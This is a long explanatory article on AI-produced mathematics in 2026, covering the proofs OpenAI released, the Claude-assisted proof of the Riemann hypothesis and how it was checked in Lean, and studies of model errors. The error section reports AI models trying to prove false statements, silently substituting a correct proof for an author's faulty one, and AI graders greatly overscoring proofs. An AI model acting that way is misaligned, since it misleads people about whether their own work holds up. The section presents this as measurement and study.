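| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how people chose the problems | Number of attempts, about 4,000 |
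| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Lean code for some results, with more promised |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations |
| Fund efforts to understand the results, with independent nonprofits choosing what to support | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and other programs |
| Stop testing advanced problems on closed models | Declined |

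The missing prompts make it harder to tell whether the results are autonomous, since a prompt could suggest a method. Readers can check this for ten results but have to rely on OpenAI's description for the other 362 groups.

The number of attempts is more useful, because OpenAI didn't give one for the ten results it released in August. But a total of 4,000 attempts doesn't show how the success rate depends on difficulty. The model might have solved half of the easier problems and almost none of the hardest, or done about equally well on both. AGMAI asked for the number of failures on comparable problems, which would help show which is true.

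Outsiders also cannot repeat the trial because the model is closed. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it needs to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics to develop tools for scientists. The company said it was working to release the model responsibly.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

The release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of a fixed number of values and each rule links two variables. In a *unique game*, the value of one variable in a rule determines the value of the other.

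For example, suppose x, y and z can each be 0, 1 or 2, and that adding 1 to 2 takes you back to 0. The rules y = x + 1, z = y + 1 and x = z + 1 can all hold, with x = 0, y = 1 and z = 2. If you change the last rule to x = z + 2, the three rules together require x to equal x + 1, which is impossible, so at most two of them can hold.

It is easy to find out whether every rule in such a puzzle can hold. You try each possible value for one variable and follow the rules to get the others. This stops working if even a few rules have to fail, because you don't know which ones to ignore. Khot conjectured that the problem then becomes extremely hard, even if you only need to tell very good puzzles from very bad ones. More precisely, for any small number ε, there is a number of values for which it is NP-hard to distinguish two cases:

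- some choice of values satisfies at least 1 − ε of the rules
- no choice satisfies more than ε of them

With ε = 0.01, these are puzzles in which you can satisfy at least 99% of the rules and puzzles in which you can satisfy at most 1%. *NP-hard* means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most experts believe no such method exists.

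The conjecture matters because it shows how well computers can approximate the answers to many other problems. One is Max Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. Michel Goemans and David Williamson published the best general method in 1995. It uses semidefinite programming to represent each point as an arrow and turn the arrows of linked points as far away from each other as possible. It then separates the arrows into two groups with a random flat cut.

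If two linked arrows are at an angle θ, the cut separates them with probability θ/180°. The calculation that positions the arrows gives the line between them a value of (1 − cos θ)/2, and these values always add up to at least the best possible cut. The ratio of the probability to the value is lowest at about 134°, where it is 0.742/0.845, or 0.878. The method's average cut is therefore always at least 87.8% of the best possible cut.

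Before OpenAI's proof, mathematicians knew that guaranteeing more than about 94.1% was NP-hard, but nobody had proved whether a fast method could do better than 87.8%. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that no fast method can, unless every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. It implies similar limits for a wide range of other problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz as saying that OpenAI also proved the main consequences without using the conjecture.

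Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the unusual part of the proof was a new kind of code. Proofs in this area often represent a value as a long table of 0s and 1s, so that a test can detect a false table by reading only a few entries. In the standard *long code*, the table for the third value lists the third bit of every possible string of bits. A *noise test* picks a random string, flips each bit with a small probability, and checks whether the table has the same entry for both strings. If that probability is 1%, a genuine table passes 99% of the time. A table that instead lists the majority bit of each string passes only about 94% of the time when the strings are long.

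The model's proof uses a code that Moshkovitz described as "completely new" instead of the long code or a known alternative, the short code. She described its construction as recursive, meaning that it repeatedly builds larger versions of the code from smaller ones. This is good evidence that the model did more than combine existing methods, although Moshkovitz was giving a first impression on the night of the release. She also thought a more natural proof might exist.

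Lean has verified the proof, and *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists it among the formalized results. The proof also settled a disagreement, since many of Moshkovitz's colleagues had doubted that the conjecture was true. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch recalls in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that in January 2026 he expected a proof to take another 10 to 20 years.

### L = BPL

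Another paper in the release shows that random choices don't let a computer with very little memory solve any more problems. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, the logarithm is about 20, so the computer might have a few hundred bits of working memory. It can reread the input any number of times but can't copy it. BPL is the class of problems that such a computer can solve if it can also make random choices and is allowed to be wrong with probability at most 1/3.

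Coin flips can save memory when a computer checks whether two points in a network are connected. The computer can start at one point and follow random lines until it reaches the other or has taken a very large number of steps. It needs to remember only where it is and how many steps it has taken. In a network of a million points, the position takes 20 bits, and a counter that goes up to a million cubed takes another 60. A systematic search would normally also need to remember which points it had visited, which could take a million bits.

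In 2005 Omer Reingold found a method that solves this problem without randomness and still uses only logarithmic memory. But it works only when you can follow every line in both directions, and it doesn't cover every problem in BPL. In the 1990s, Michael Saks and Shiyu Zhou showed that every problem in BPL can be solved without randomness using memory proportional to at most (log n)^1.5. For an input of a million bits, that is about 89 units of memory, compared with 20 for logarithmic memory, and the difference grows with the input. Later work improved their bound only slightly.

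The equation L = BPL means this extra memory is unnecessary. Any method that uses coin flips and logarithmic memory has a counterpart that uses no coin flips and only a constant factor more memory, though it may take much longer. The result doesn't settle the better-known question of whether randomness helps computers with limited time.

Experts had little doubt that L = BPL was true, and Aaronson describes a group of researchers who were trying to prove it, so it is a good example of a model finishing something that specialists had worked on directly. But the evidence for it is weaker than for the Unique Games Conjecture. Fortnow's list from the day after the release marks the Unique Games proof and a faster method for multiplying matrices as formalized in Lean, but not the proof of L = BPL.

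### Fourier transforms and waves

In November, OpenAI improved on one of its October results, which concerned the discrete Fourier transform. This transform takes n numbers, such as measurements of a sound, and calculates how much of each frequency they contain. Doing this directly takes about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n. For a billion numbers, that is about 30 billion steps instead of a billion billion.

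One of OpenAI's October papers lowered the number of steps from n log n to about n(log n)^0.9999999999999. Aaronson gives the number of 9s only roughly, but the saving is far too small to matter in practice. On 24 November OpenAI found the exact rate of growth for a standard model of computation that uses only additions and multiplications by constants. According to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026), about n√(log n) steps are enough, and no method of this kind can have a slower rate of growth. For a billion numbers, log n is about 30 and √(log n) is about 5.5, although the constant factors could cancel out the benefit. The result has a Lean proof.

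OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves posed in 1991. A wave can focus sharply at one moment, as ripples do when they meet at the center of a round pool, but it soon spreads out again. The conjecture gives a precise limit on how strongly a wave can focus on average over a period.

Local smoothing also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns sets that contain a line segment of length 1 in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but according to the conjecture it must have the same dimension as the space around it. Mathematicians proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025, and OpenAI claimed the four-dimensional case in its October release. The models found the proof of local smoothing on 18 October and put it into Lean the next day. OpenAI published both the proof and the Lean version on 26 October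 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

### VP versus VNP

On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Leslie Valiant had posed the question in the late 1970s as an algebraic version of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

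The question reduces to comparing two formulas for a square grid of numbers. For a 2 × 2 grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas for larger grids have many more terms, but the only difference is still that the determinant subtracts some of them and the permanent adds them all. The minus signs allow shortcuts that make the determinant much easier to compute. A 30 × 30 determinant takes roughly 30³, or 27,000, steps, while the best known methods for the permanent take about 2³⁰, or a billion.

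Valiant conjectured that no method using only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent of an n×n matrix in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's proof gives a minimum of about exp((log n)^(4/3)) steps, ignoring constants. This equals n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3), which keeps increasing as n grows, so the number of steps eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. OpenAI's minimum is slightly lower, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both are far below 2ⁿ, and it is still unknown how many steps the permanent requires.

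Both proofs appear to compress a calculation and then use *diagonalization*, a method from the 19th century. Diagonalization constructs something that can't be on a given list by making it differ from the first item in one place, the second in another, and so on. The proofs don't use Geometric Complexity Theory, a large research program that mathematicians had developed for this problem. Lean accepted both proofs.

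The result also shows how quickly the models were improving. You can turn a 2 × 2 permanent into a determinant of the same size by changing the sign of one off-diagonal entry, but a larger permanent needs a determinant larger than itself. The October release included a proof that the determinant's size must grow at least as fast as n³ for an n × n permanent, up from the previous best bound of n². Seven weeks later, Anthropic's proof showed that no fixed power of n is enough.

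Whether P and NP are different is still an open question. Aaronson said the proof raised his confidence from 95% to 96% that they are different. His confidence had been 97% before OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a related conjecture about how long some NP problems take to solve.

The same week, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved another old problem with a model that anyone can use. They published a method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. It runs in time proportional to the size of the network without making random choices, which earlier methods needed to run that fast. The three wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then checked and simplified the proof, so this result has human authors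 who understand it and take responsibility for it, as AGMAI recommends.

### The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about four-dimensional spheres. The surface of an ordinary ball is a two-dimensional sphere, because you need two numbers to give a position on it. A four-dimensional sphere is the surface of a five-dimensional ball.

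Two spaces are continuously equivalent if you can match their points without tearing either space, and smoothly equivalent if you can also do this without creating or flattening any creases or corners. A square and a circle are continuously but not smoothly equivalent, because the matching has to flatten the square's corners. In 1956 John Milnor discovered *exotic* spheres in seven dimensions, which are smooth spaces that match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. There are none in one, two or three dimensions. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture says there are none in four dimensions either.

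The model constructed exotic four-dimensional spheres, which shows that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result has a Lean proof. The original Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–2003, is about three-dimensional spaces and remains true.

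## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and outsiders confirmed it by computer within a day. Claude and an expert worked on the proof for several weeks, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, so it is harder to tell what Claude could have done alone.

### Zeros and primes

The Riemann zeta function starts as an infinite sum:

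ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

For s = 2 the sum is π²/6, or about 1.645. In the 18th century Leonhard Euler found that you get the same result by multiplying together the numbers 1/(1 − 1/pˢ) for every prime p. This works because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, and it means the function contains information about the primes.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann let s be a complex number, a + bi, and extended the function to values of s for which the sum is infinite. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. It is also zero at infinitely many other points, whose real part a is between 0 and 1. One of them is close to 0.5 + 14.13i. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, which puts them on one vertical line, the *critical line*.

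Each zero adds a wave to the count of primes up to x, and a zero with real part a makes a wave whose height grows roughly like xᵃ. If every zero is on the critical line, the waves grow only about as fast as √x. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains the result in terms of chance. If each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln(x), you would expect about 78,630 primes up to a million. The actual count is 78,498, about 130 fewer. The hypothesis is that, apart from logarithmic factors, this error never grows faster than √x, which is 1,000 when x is a million.

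A Dirichlet L-function is a similar sum in which the weight of each term depends on the remainder when the term's number is divided by a fixed integer. In 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, for example, that integer is 4. The *generalized Riemann hypothesis* for these functions is that their zeros with real parts between 0 and 1 are also on the critical line, which would mean that the primes are spread very evenly among the possible remainders.

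### Claude's attempt in August

In the summer of 2026 Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic, Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again and then mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it did prove that at least 67.2% of the zeros are on the critical line. The previous record was 41.6%.

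Hugh Montgomery showed in 1973 that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, at least two thirds of the zeros are *simple*, meaning that they don't coincide with other zeros. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, which lists Claude as its author, reaches this result without assuming the hypothesis. The new step is similar to a fact about lists of numbers. If the numbers add up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, at least five must be positive. Claude applied an inequality of this kind to values calculated from the zeros. In simplified form, a zero on the line gives a positive value. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, and each pair gives one positive and one negative value. If there must be many positive values, there can't be many such pairs.

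Papers by Aryan, Bombieri and a group of four mathematicians contained most of the other ingredients, but nobody had combined them this way. Claude downloaded 54 papers to check that the result was new. Two specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper, and the result has a Lean proof.

Anthropic didn't expect the technique to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A single zero off the line would make the hypothesis false, and even a proof that 100% of zeros are on the line wouldn't have ruled that out, because the percentage is a long-run average. In the same sense, perfect squares make up 0% of whole numbers, yet there are infinitely many of them.

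### OpenAI's limit of 7/8

OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. A statement of this kind, with any fixed limit below 1, is called a *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*. Until then, nobody had been able to rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

The effect on the primes is large, though much smaller than that of the full hypothesis. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a limit of 7/8 means the usual estimate of this number is off by at most about 10²¹, or 5%. The Riemann hypothesis reduces this bound to about 10¹².

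Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University as saying that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version. The proof used techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech had pioneered, and Dunn called it a "surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof introduced no new concepts, which surprised mathematicians who had expected any such proof to need them. Number theorists had worked through the argument by the time the article appeared, less than two weeks after the release.

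Few people expected the full proof to follow soon, but it appeared 45 days after OpenAI's release. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* reports that Terence Tao called the October result the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years and predicted that people and AI together might prove the whole hypothesis by 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 2035 just before the announcement.

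### How the argument works

The proof imitates a method for an already solved version of the problem. That version is about equations in a *finite field*, a number system with finitely many elements, such as the remainders after division by a prime. It limits how far the number of solutions can be from the expected number. André Weil proved it in the 1940s, and Sergei Stepanov later found a more elementary approach.

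Stepanov's approach is to build an extra polynomial that is zero several times at every solution, as (x − 2)³ is zero three times at x = 2. The number of times is the zero's *multiplicity*. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, even counting repeats. So if a polynomial of degree 100 is zero five times at every solution, there can be at most 20 solutions. A higher multiplicity for the same degree lowers that maximum.

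You can recognize a repeated zero by taking derivatives, but there is no obvious way to take the derivative of a whole number. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating multiplicity with a chain of *theta lifts*. A theta lift turns a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or about 1,000 when X is a million.

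An online guide, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), divides the argument into three steps:

1. The chain of lifts gives an upper limit, only slightly above √x, on how far certain sums over primes can rise above their expected values. The limit holds throughout long ranges, such as from a million to a billion, and there are such ranges as far out as you like.
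2. This limit rules out zeros to the right of the critical line. A zero with real part 0.6 would make the sums swing up and down by about x^0.6, so they would eventually break the limit. An upper limit is enough because the swings go both ways.
3. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, so any zero to the left would have a partner to the right. There are none on the right, and therefore none on the left either.

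The second and third steps use well-understood mathematics. The first step is harder and needs several large theories besides theta lifts. Tao wrote that, on a very early look, the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a set of connections between number theory and symmetry.

### What Alpöge and Claude each did

As a student, the number theorist Alpöge planned to work on the Riemann hypothesis decades later and tried to learn every tool that might help. The rough timeline in his four-page announcement begins on 6 October with an idea from OpenAI's release, which he recognized as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity, and ends on 16 November with the generalized hypothesis.

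Alpöge chose the direction. He wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler "toy" setting, and he guided Claude to a comparable setting for the real problem. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that from there "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude proposed the length of the chain and had the technical mastery to carry it through. Much of that work was on *automorphic forms*, functions with very many symmetries, and Alpöge admits he has little mastery of the complicated cases the proof needs. He paraphrased some parts of the timeline from a summary by Claude, and he warned that his descriptions might make no sense.

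*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) describes months of extensive human guidance, while the timeline covers just under six weeks. Both descriptions may be fair, since Alpöge had been working with Claude on other problems for much longer. But almost everything known about the division of labor comes from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic published detailed transcripts for the August result, and a similar record for this proof would let outsiders see which ideas came from whom.

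### Could the model have done it alone?

Quanta Magazine contrasts the proof with other recent AI results because this one seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. In OpenAI's October trial, the model usually had to find an approach by itself after one prompt. Alpöge supplied the approach for the Riemann proof, so it is weaker evidence that a model can work autonomously than the unit distance proof is.

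It is also stronger evidence of how much difficult mathematics a model can do. Claude suggested a central idea, rather than only filling in the details of an expert's plan, and then worked in areas where the expert couldn't follow everything.

Marcus goes further and concludes that current AI could not have found the proof on its own. That may be true, but the evidence shows only that Claude didn't. The closest test was the August attempt, when Sumner gave encouragement but no mathematical help and Claude failed to prove the hypothesis. However, that attempt came before OpenAI published the idea that begins Alpöge's timeline, and it was much shorter than the effort that produced the proof. Anthropic may also have improved the model since then. A fair test is harder now that the proof is public, because a new model could learn the method from it.

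Alpöge may also have succeeded partly because he had access to better models and more computing power than other mathematicians. The number theorist who writes the blog Persiflage raises this possibility in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), and thinks that both skill and access must have played a part. You could test how much each mattered by giving several number theorists the same model and budget, but nobody has reported doing so.

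An expert may also help by insisting that a problem is worth attempting. In August, Claude doubted it could make meaningful progress, and Anthropic thinks encouraging it helped. Mowshowitz reproduces a later forecast in which Claude put the chance of success within 40 days at 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. A model that underestimates its abilities this much might give up on problems it can solve.

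No expert working without AI has an accepted proof either. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford, who had planned to wait another year, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, readers using AI models had reported problems with the draft, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Persiflage doubts that the draft will succeed but doesn't take those reports at face value, because ChatGPT often treats easily fixed errors as serious.

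### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released only Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. He denies a cynical explanation for the timing. Readers didn't have to trust him or the company about the theorem, because anyone with a powerful enough computer could check the code.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT was among the first to check the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the time and result of each check. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate set of checks, and the results are in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The table shows the main checks in order.

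| Date | Who | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Sutherland | Compile every file | No errors |
| 20 November | Sutherland | List the axioms used | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| 20 November | Sutherland | Recheck every file with Lean's kernel | Accepted |
| 20 November | Sutherland | Check the exported proof with nanoda and con-leche | Both accepted it |
| 20 November | Sutherland | Compare the theorems with separately written statements | All five matched |
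| 21 November | Lean and Mathlib communities | Answer Buzzard's four questions about Lean proofs | Riemann hypothesis certified |
| 21 November | Rubinstein | Compile, list axioms, recheck with Lean's kernel and nanoda | All passed |
| 26 November | Rubinstein | Check a much shorter version with six kernels | All accepted it |

Comparing the statements was easier than for many AI-written proofs because Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before anyone had a proof, so neither Claude nor Alpöge could have chosen a convenient version. Lean requires every function to have a value for every input, so it assigns ζ(1) a value even though the actual zeta function is infinite there. Mathlib's statement avoids any problem by excluding s = 1 along with the trivial zeros.

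By the time the Lean and Mathlib communities published their certificate, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, but a few slow checks were unfinished. Maier reports that on 22 November the default and "paranoid" versions of Lean's own kernel were still checking the full exported proof, and the official comparator run hadn't finished its kernel checks. The kernel had already accepted every compiled file, and no check had rejected anything.

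Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the certificate covers only the ordinary Riemann hypothesis. The code also proves four theorems about the generalized version. Sutherland's and Rubinstein's checks included all five theorems, so the evidence for the generalized hypothesis is also very strong. This version applies only to Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians often use the same name for a statement about a much wider class of functions, and that statement is still open.

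Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run their checks of a proof that Claude wrote. But the verdicts come from ordinary programs that other people wrote, and Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone can repeat the checks without Claude.

Mathematicians can also build on the theorem before they understand its proof. Lean users combined it with existing code to prove Robin's inequality, which mathematicians already knew was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The inequality limits how large the sum of a number's divisors can be, for every whole number above 5,040. The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, which is below the limit of about 39,878. Thousands of other published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, which is now a theorem.

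### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Lean users soon tried to shorten the proof. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that automatic tools for deleting unused code could remove only about 8%, and that the trimmed version didn't compile. The users also found that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds tools for it, including a lot of established theory that Mathlib lacked.

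On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and the other has about 300,000 lines and includes explanations for human readers. The compact edition compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary 12-core machine. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud computer. Rubinstein confirmed that the theorem statements hadn't changed, and the compact edition passed checks by six kernels in five hours.

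Most of the original length was therefore unnecessary. Alpöge had also exaggerated the length of the written version, which he put at more than 250,000 pages when it was about 60,000. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later said this was a joke and that he had deliberately made the text longer.

Jay used the higher figure to estimate that the compact proof would fill just under 1,300 pages. The lower figure, 60,000 pages, gives about 310. Either estimate could be far off, because compact code may need much more explanation per line. But both suggest that a determined specialist could read the compact proof, unlike the original.

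### Progress in understanding the proof

The announcement explained the mathematics only in fragments, and specialists couldn't follow them. One told Quanta Magazine that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". Alpöge plans to write a proper paper and give talks, and he expects others to find much shorter arguments.

Rubinstein produced a first guide of 164 pages on 21 November, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, and a second version of 265 pages the next day. The guide covers only the Riemann zeta function and tries to explain the proof in the language of classical number theory. Its central statement is an upper bound on a weighted sum over primes and their powers. The guide shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from that bound and works through the simplest case of the construction in full.

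The second version reduces the limit to thirteen statements but doesn't yet prove any of them outright. The Lean code establishes the theorem without them, but readers still can't follow the whole argument in ordinary mathematical language. The missing part includes the hardest step, in which the chain of theta lifts replaces multiplicity.

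## Experiments on errors and consistency

The Riemann proof is an example of the best work a model has produced with an expert's help. To rely on a model day to day, a mathematician also needs to know how often it is wrong. Researchers have measured this by giving models false statements to prove, having experts mark complete proofs, and asking the same question more than once. Models have become better at writing proofs since 2025, but even the best still answer some questions correctly on one try and wrongly on the next.

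### Proving something false

Mathematicians often try to prove statements that turn out to be false, so a useful assistant has to notice when a statement is false. *BrokenMath* (2025) tested whether models do. The researchers used a language model to turn theorems from advanced competitions into plausible but false statements, which an expert then checked.

Another language model sorted the answers into four categories, ranging from trying to prove the false statement (the worst) to disproving it and working out what the original theorem must have been (the best). GPT-5 did better than the other models in the test, but it still accepted the false statement 29% of the time. Competition training may be part of the reason, because the statements that contestants are told to prove are always true.

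The 29% figure is more than a year old, and newer models can behave quite differently on research problems. On the unit distance conjecture, for example, OpenAI's model mostly looked for a counterexample, which is the opposite of what *BrokenMath* found. But one famous success isn't enough to estimate a current rate.

A model can also hide a mistake in a proof by replacing it with a correct proof. When Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement with a faulty proof, it returned a correct Lean proof. That is fine for someone who wants the theorem, but it would mislead an author who wanted to know whether their own argument worked.

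### Experts marking complete proofs

In spring 2025, models could often find the final answer to a competition problem without being able to prove it. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested several reasoning models on the six problems of that year's US olympiad within hours of their release, so the solutions couldn't have been in the training data. Human experts marked the full written solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 25% of the points, and every other model got less than 5%.

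Models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad four months later, and full marks in 2026. The contests and models differ, so these scores don't measure one model's progress, but they leave little doubt that the 2025 result is out of date for school-level proofs.

First Proof's October round showed that AI models' research-level proofs still contain serious errors. A wrong proof could lose as much as a correct one gained, so a model did best to answer only when its proof was more likely right than wrong. Siege was right on 60% of the questions it chose to answer, while GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and was right on 70%. The difference means little with so few questions, but the results show no sign that Siege was good at recognizing which of its proofs were wrong.

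### AI graders and human graders

Using a model to mark proofs would save experts a lot of time. Petrov and colleagues tried this with two models on the US olympiad solutions and found that both scored them far too high, by a factor of up to 20. The models gave credit for steps that the human graders considered wrong or unjustified.

In Google DeepMind's trial on 700 Erdős problems, which are research questions, an AI verifier passed 137 answers that people later judged fundamentally flawed. If nearly all of the 488 answers it rejected were also wrong, it passed about 22% of the wrong answers it checked.

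A 22% error rate does more damage when fewer of the answers are correct. Suppose the same verifier marked 100 proofs, 70 of them correct, and passed all 70. It would also pass about 7 of the 30 wrong ones, so fewer than one in ten accepted proofs would be wrong. In the Erdős trial, where correct answers were rare, more than two in three accepted proofs were wrong. An AI grader can therefore agree well with human graders on a test that models mostly pass and still be unreliable on open problems.

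A model's report of a specific error is easier to use than its approval of a proof, because the reader can check the objection at the line in question. The reliability of an approval depends on how well the model read the whole proof.

### The same question twice

*System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024) describes an early test of consistency. When the researchers repeated several school exam questions, o1-preview and GPT-4o sometimes gave wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly. The researchers then had both models retake the whole exam and asked three of the questions 20 times each. They also took one question that o1-preview had got wrong in a newer exam and repeated it 250 times.

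Asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer helps if the model is right more often than not. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority answer from 21 independent tries is then right about 83% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 17% of the time, so voting makes the result worse. Voting works best for short answers, because two correct proofs of a theorem can look completely different.

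*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a much newer test, covers easier material. Google researchers published it in November. Its 544 questions are easy for people and are based on questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly on repeated tries and on close variants.

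The drop means that, on average, a top model got at least a tenth of the questions right on one try and wrong on another try or on a slightly different version. If a model always failed on the same questions, asking again wouldn't lower its score. Small error rates also add up over repeated tries. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each try has only an 86% chance of being right five times in a row, if the tries are independent.

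In *Humanity's First Exam*, which does not test research mathematics, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text. A model that misreads a picture may still be excellent at algebra. But a long proof also depends on getting many steps right in a row. A model that had a 99% chance of getting each step right and never rechecked its work would complete a 100-step proof correctly only 37% of the time. Reasoning models do recheck their work, which is one reason they can write long proofs.

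GPT-6 Astra's results on Erdős problems also varied between attempts. Lean could identify the successful attempts, so the failures cost money but did not cast doubt on the successes.

### AI readers and a 940-page draft

In November 2026, AI models helped find problems in a proof written by a person, Alessandro Masullo's draft on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Vakil (2026), the president of the American Mathematical Society, wrote in *Hurried Announcement* that the draft, *The Music of the Primes*, was "so far looking good". Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford and Masullo's former adviser, had been reading the draft for months.

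Masullo had worked on the proof for about 12 years. *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, says Masullo considered the mathematics complete but the text unfinished. In a later statement, Masullo said the draft wasn't fit to submit or circulate, contained many known errors, and would have taken about another year to revise.

The draft starts from a formula of André Weil that equates a sum over primes with a sum over the zeros of an L-function. In 1998 Alain Connes found a related formula that covers only finitely many primes at a time. Masullo planned to extend it to all primes by splitting the calculation prime by prime and showing that all but finitely many pieces contribute nothing. With a new way of measuring the size of functions, only the zeros in a narrow strip around the critical line would then count. Shrinking the strip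 would rule out zeros off the line.

Torres recounts that within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems to Vakil. The Indian news agency IANS (2026) reports Vakil's view that Masullo would have to resolve these problems before mathematicians could accept the proof.

Some of the problems were obvious. According to APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), the draft had 17 undefined references, and the chapter that was supposed to deduce the hypothesis was two pages long and left out the statement of its main theorem. On page 514, where the draft should have combined the pieces for different primes, there was only a heading and a footnote that said "Include section." One reader who went through the draft with AI tools thought the formula for individual primes might be a real contribution. But the missing step from individual primes to all primes is nearly equivalent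 to the generalized hypothesis itself.

The reported mathematical errors are more interesting than the missing section, which people could find without an advanced model. According to a summary by the mathematician John Baez, cited by 财联社, readers using AI found a key calculation that may be wrong and an inference that doesn't follow. Conrad said that the manuscript was undergoing major revision. It isn't clear which of the reported errors Masullo and Conrad already knew about, so we can't conclude that the models were better referees than Conrad. But the case does show that they can help people get through 940 specialized pages in hours instead of months.

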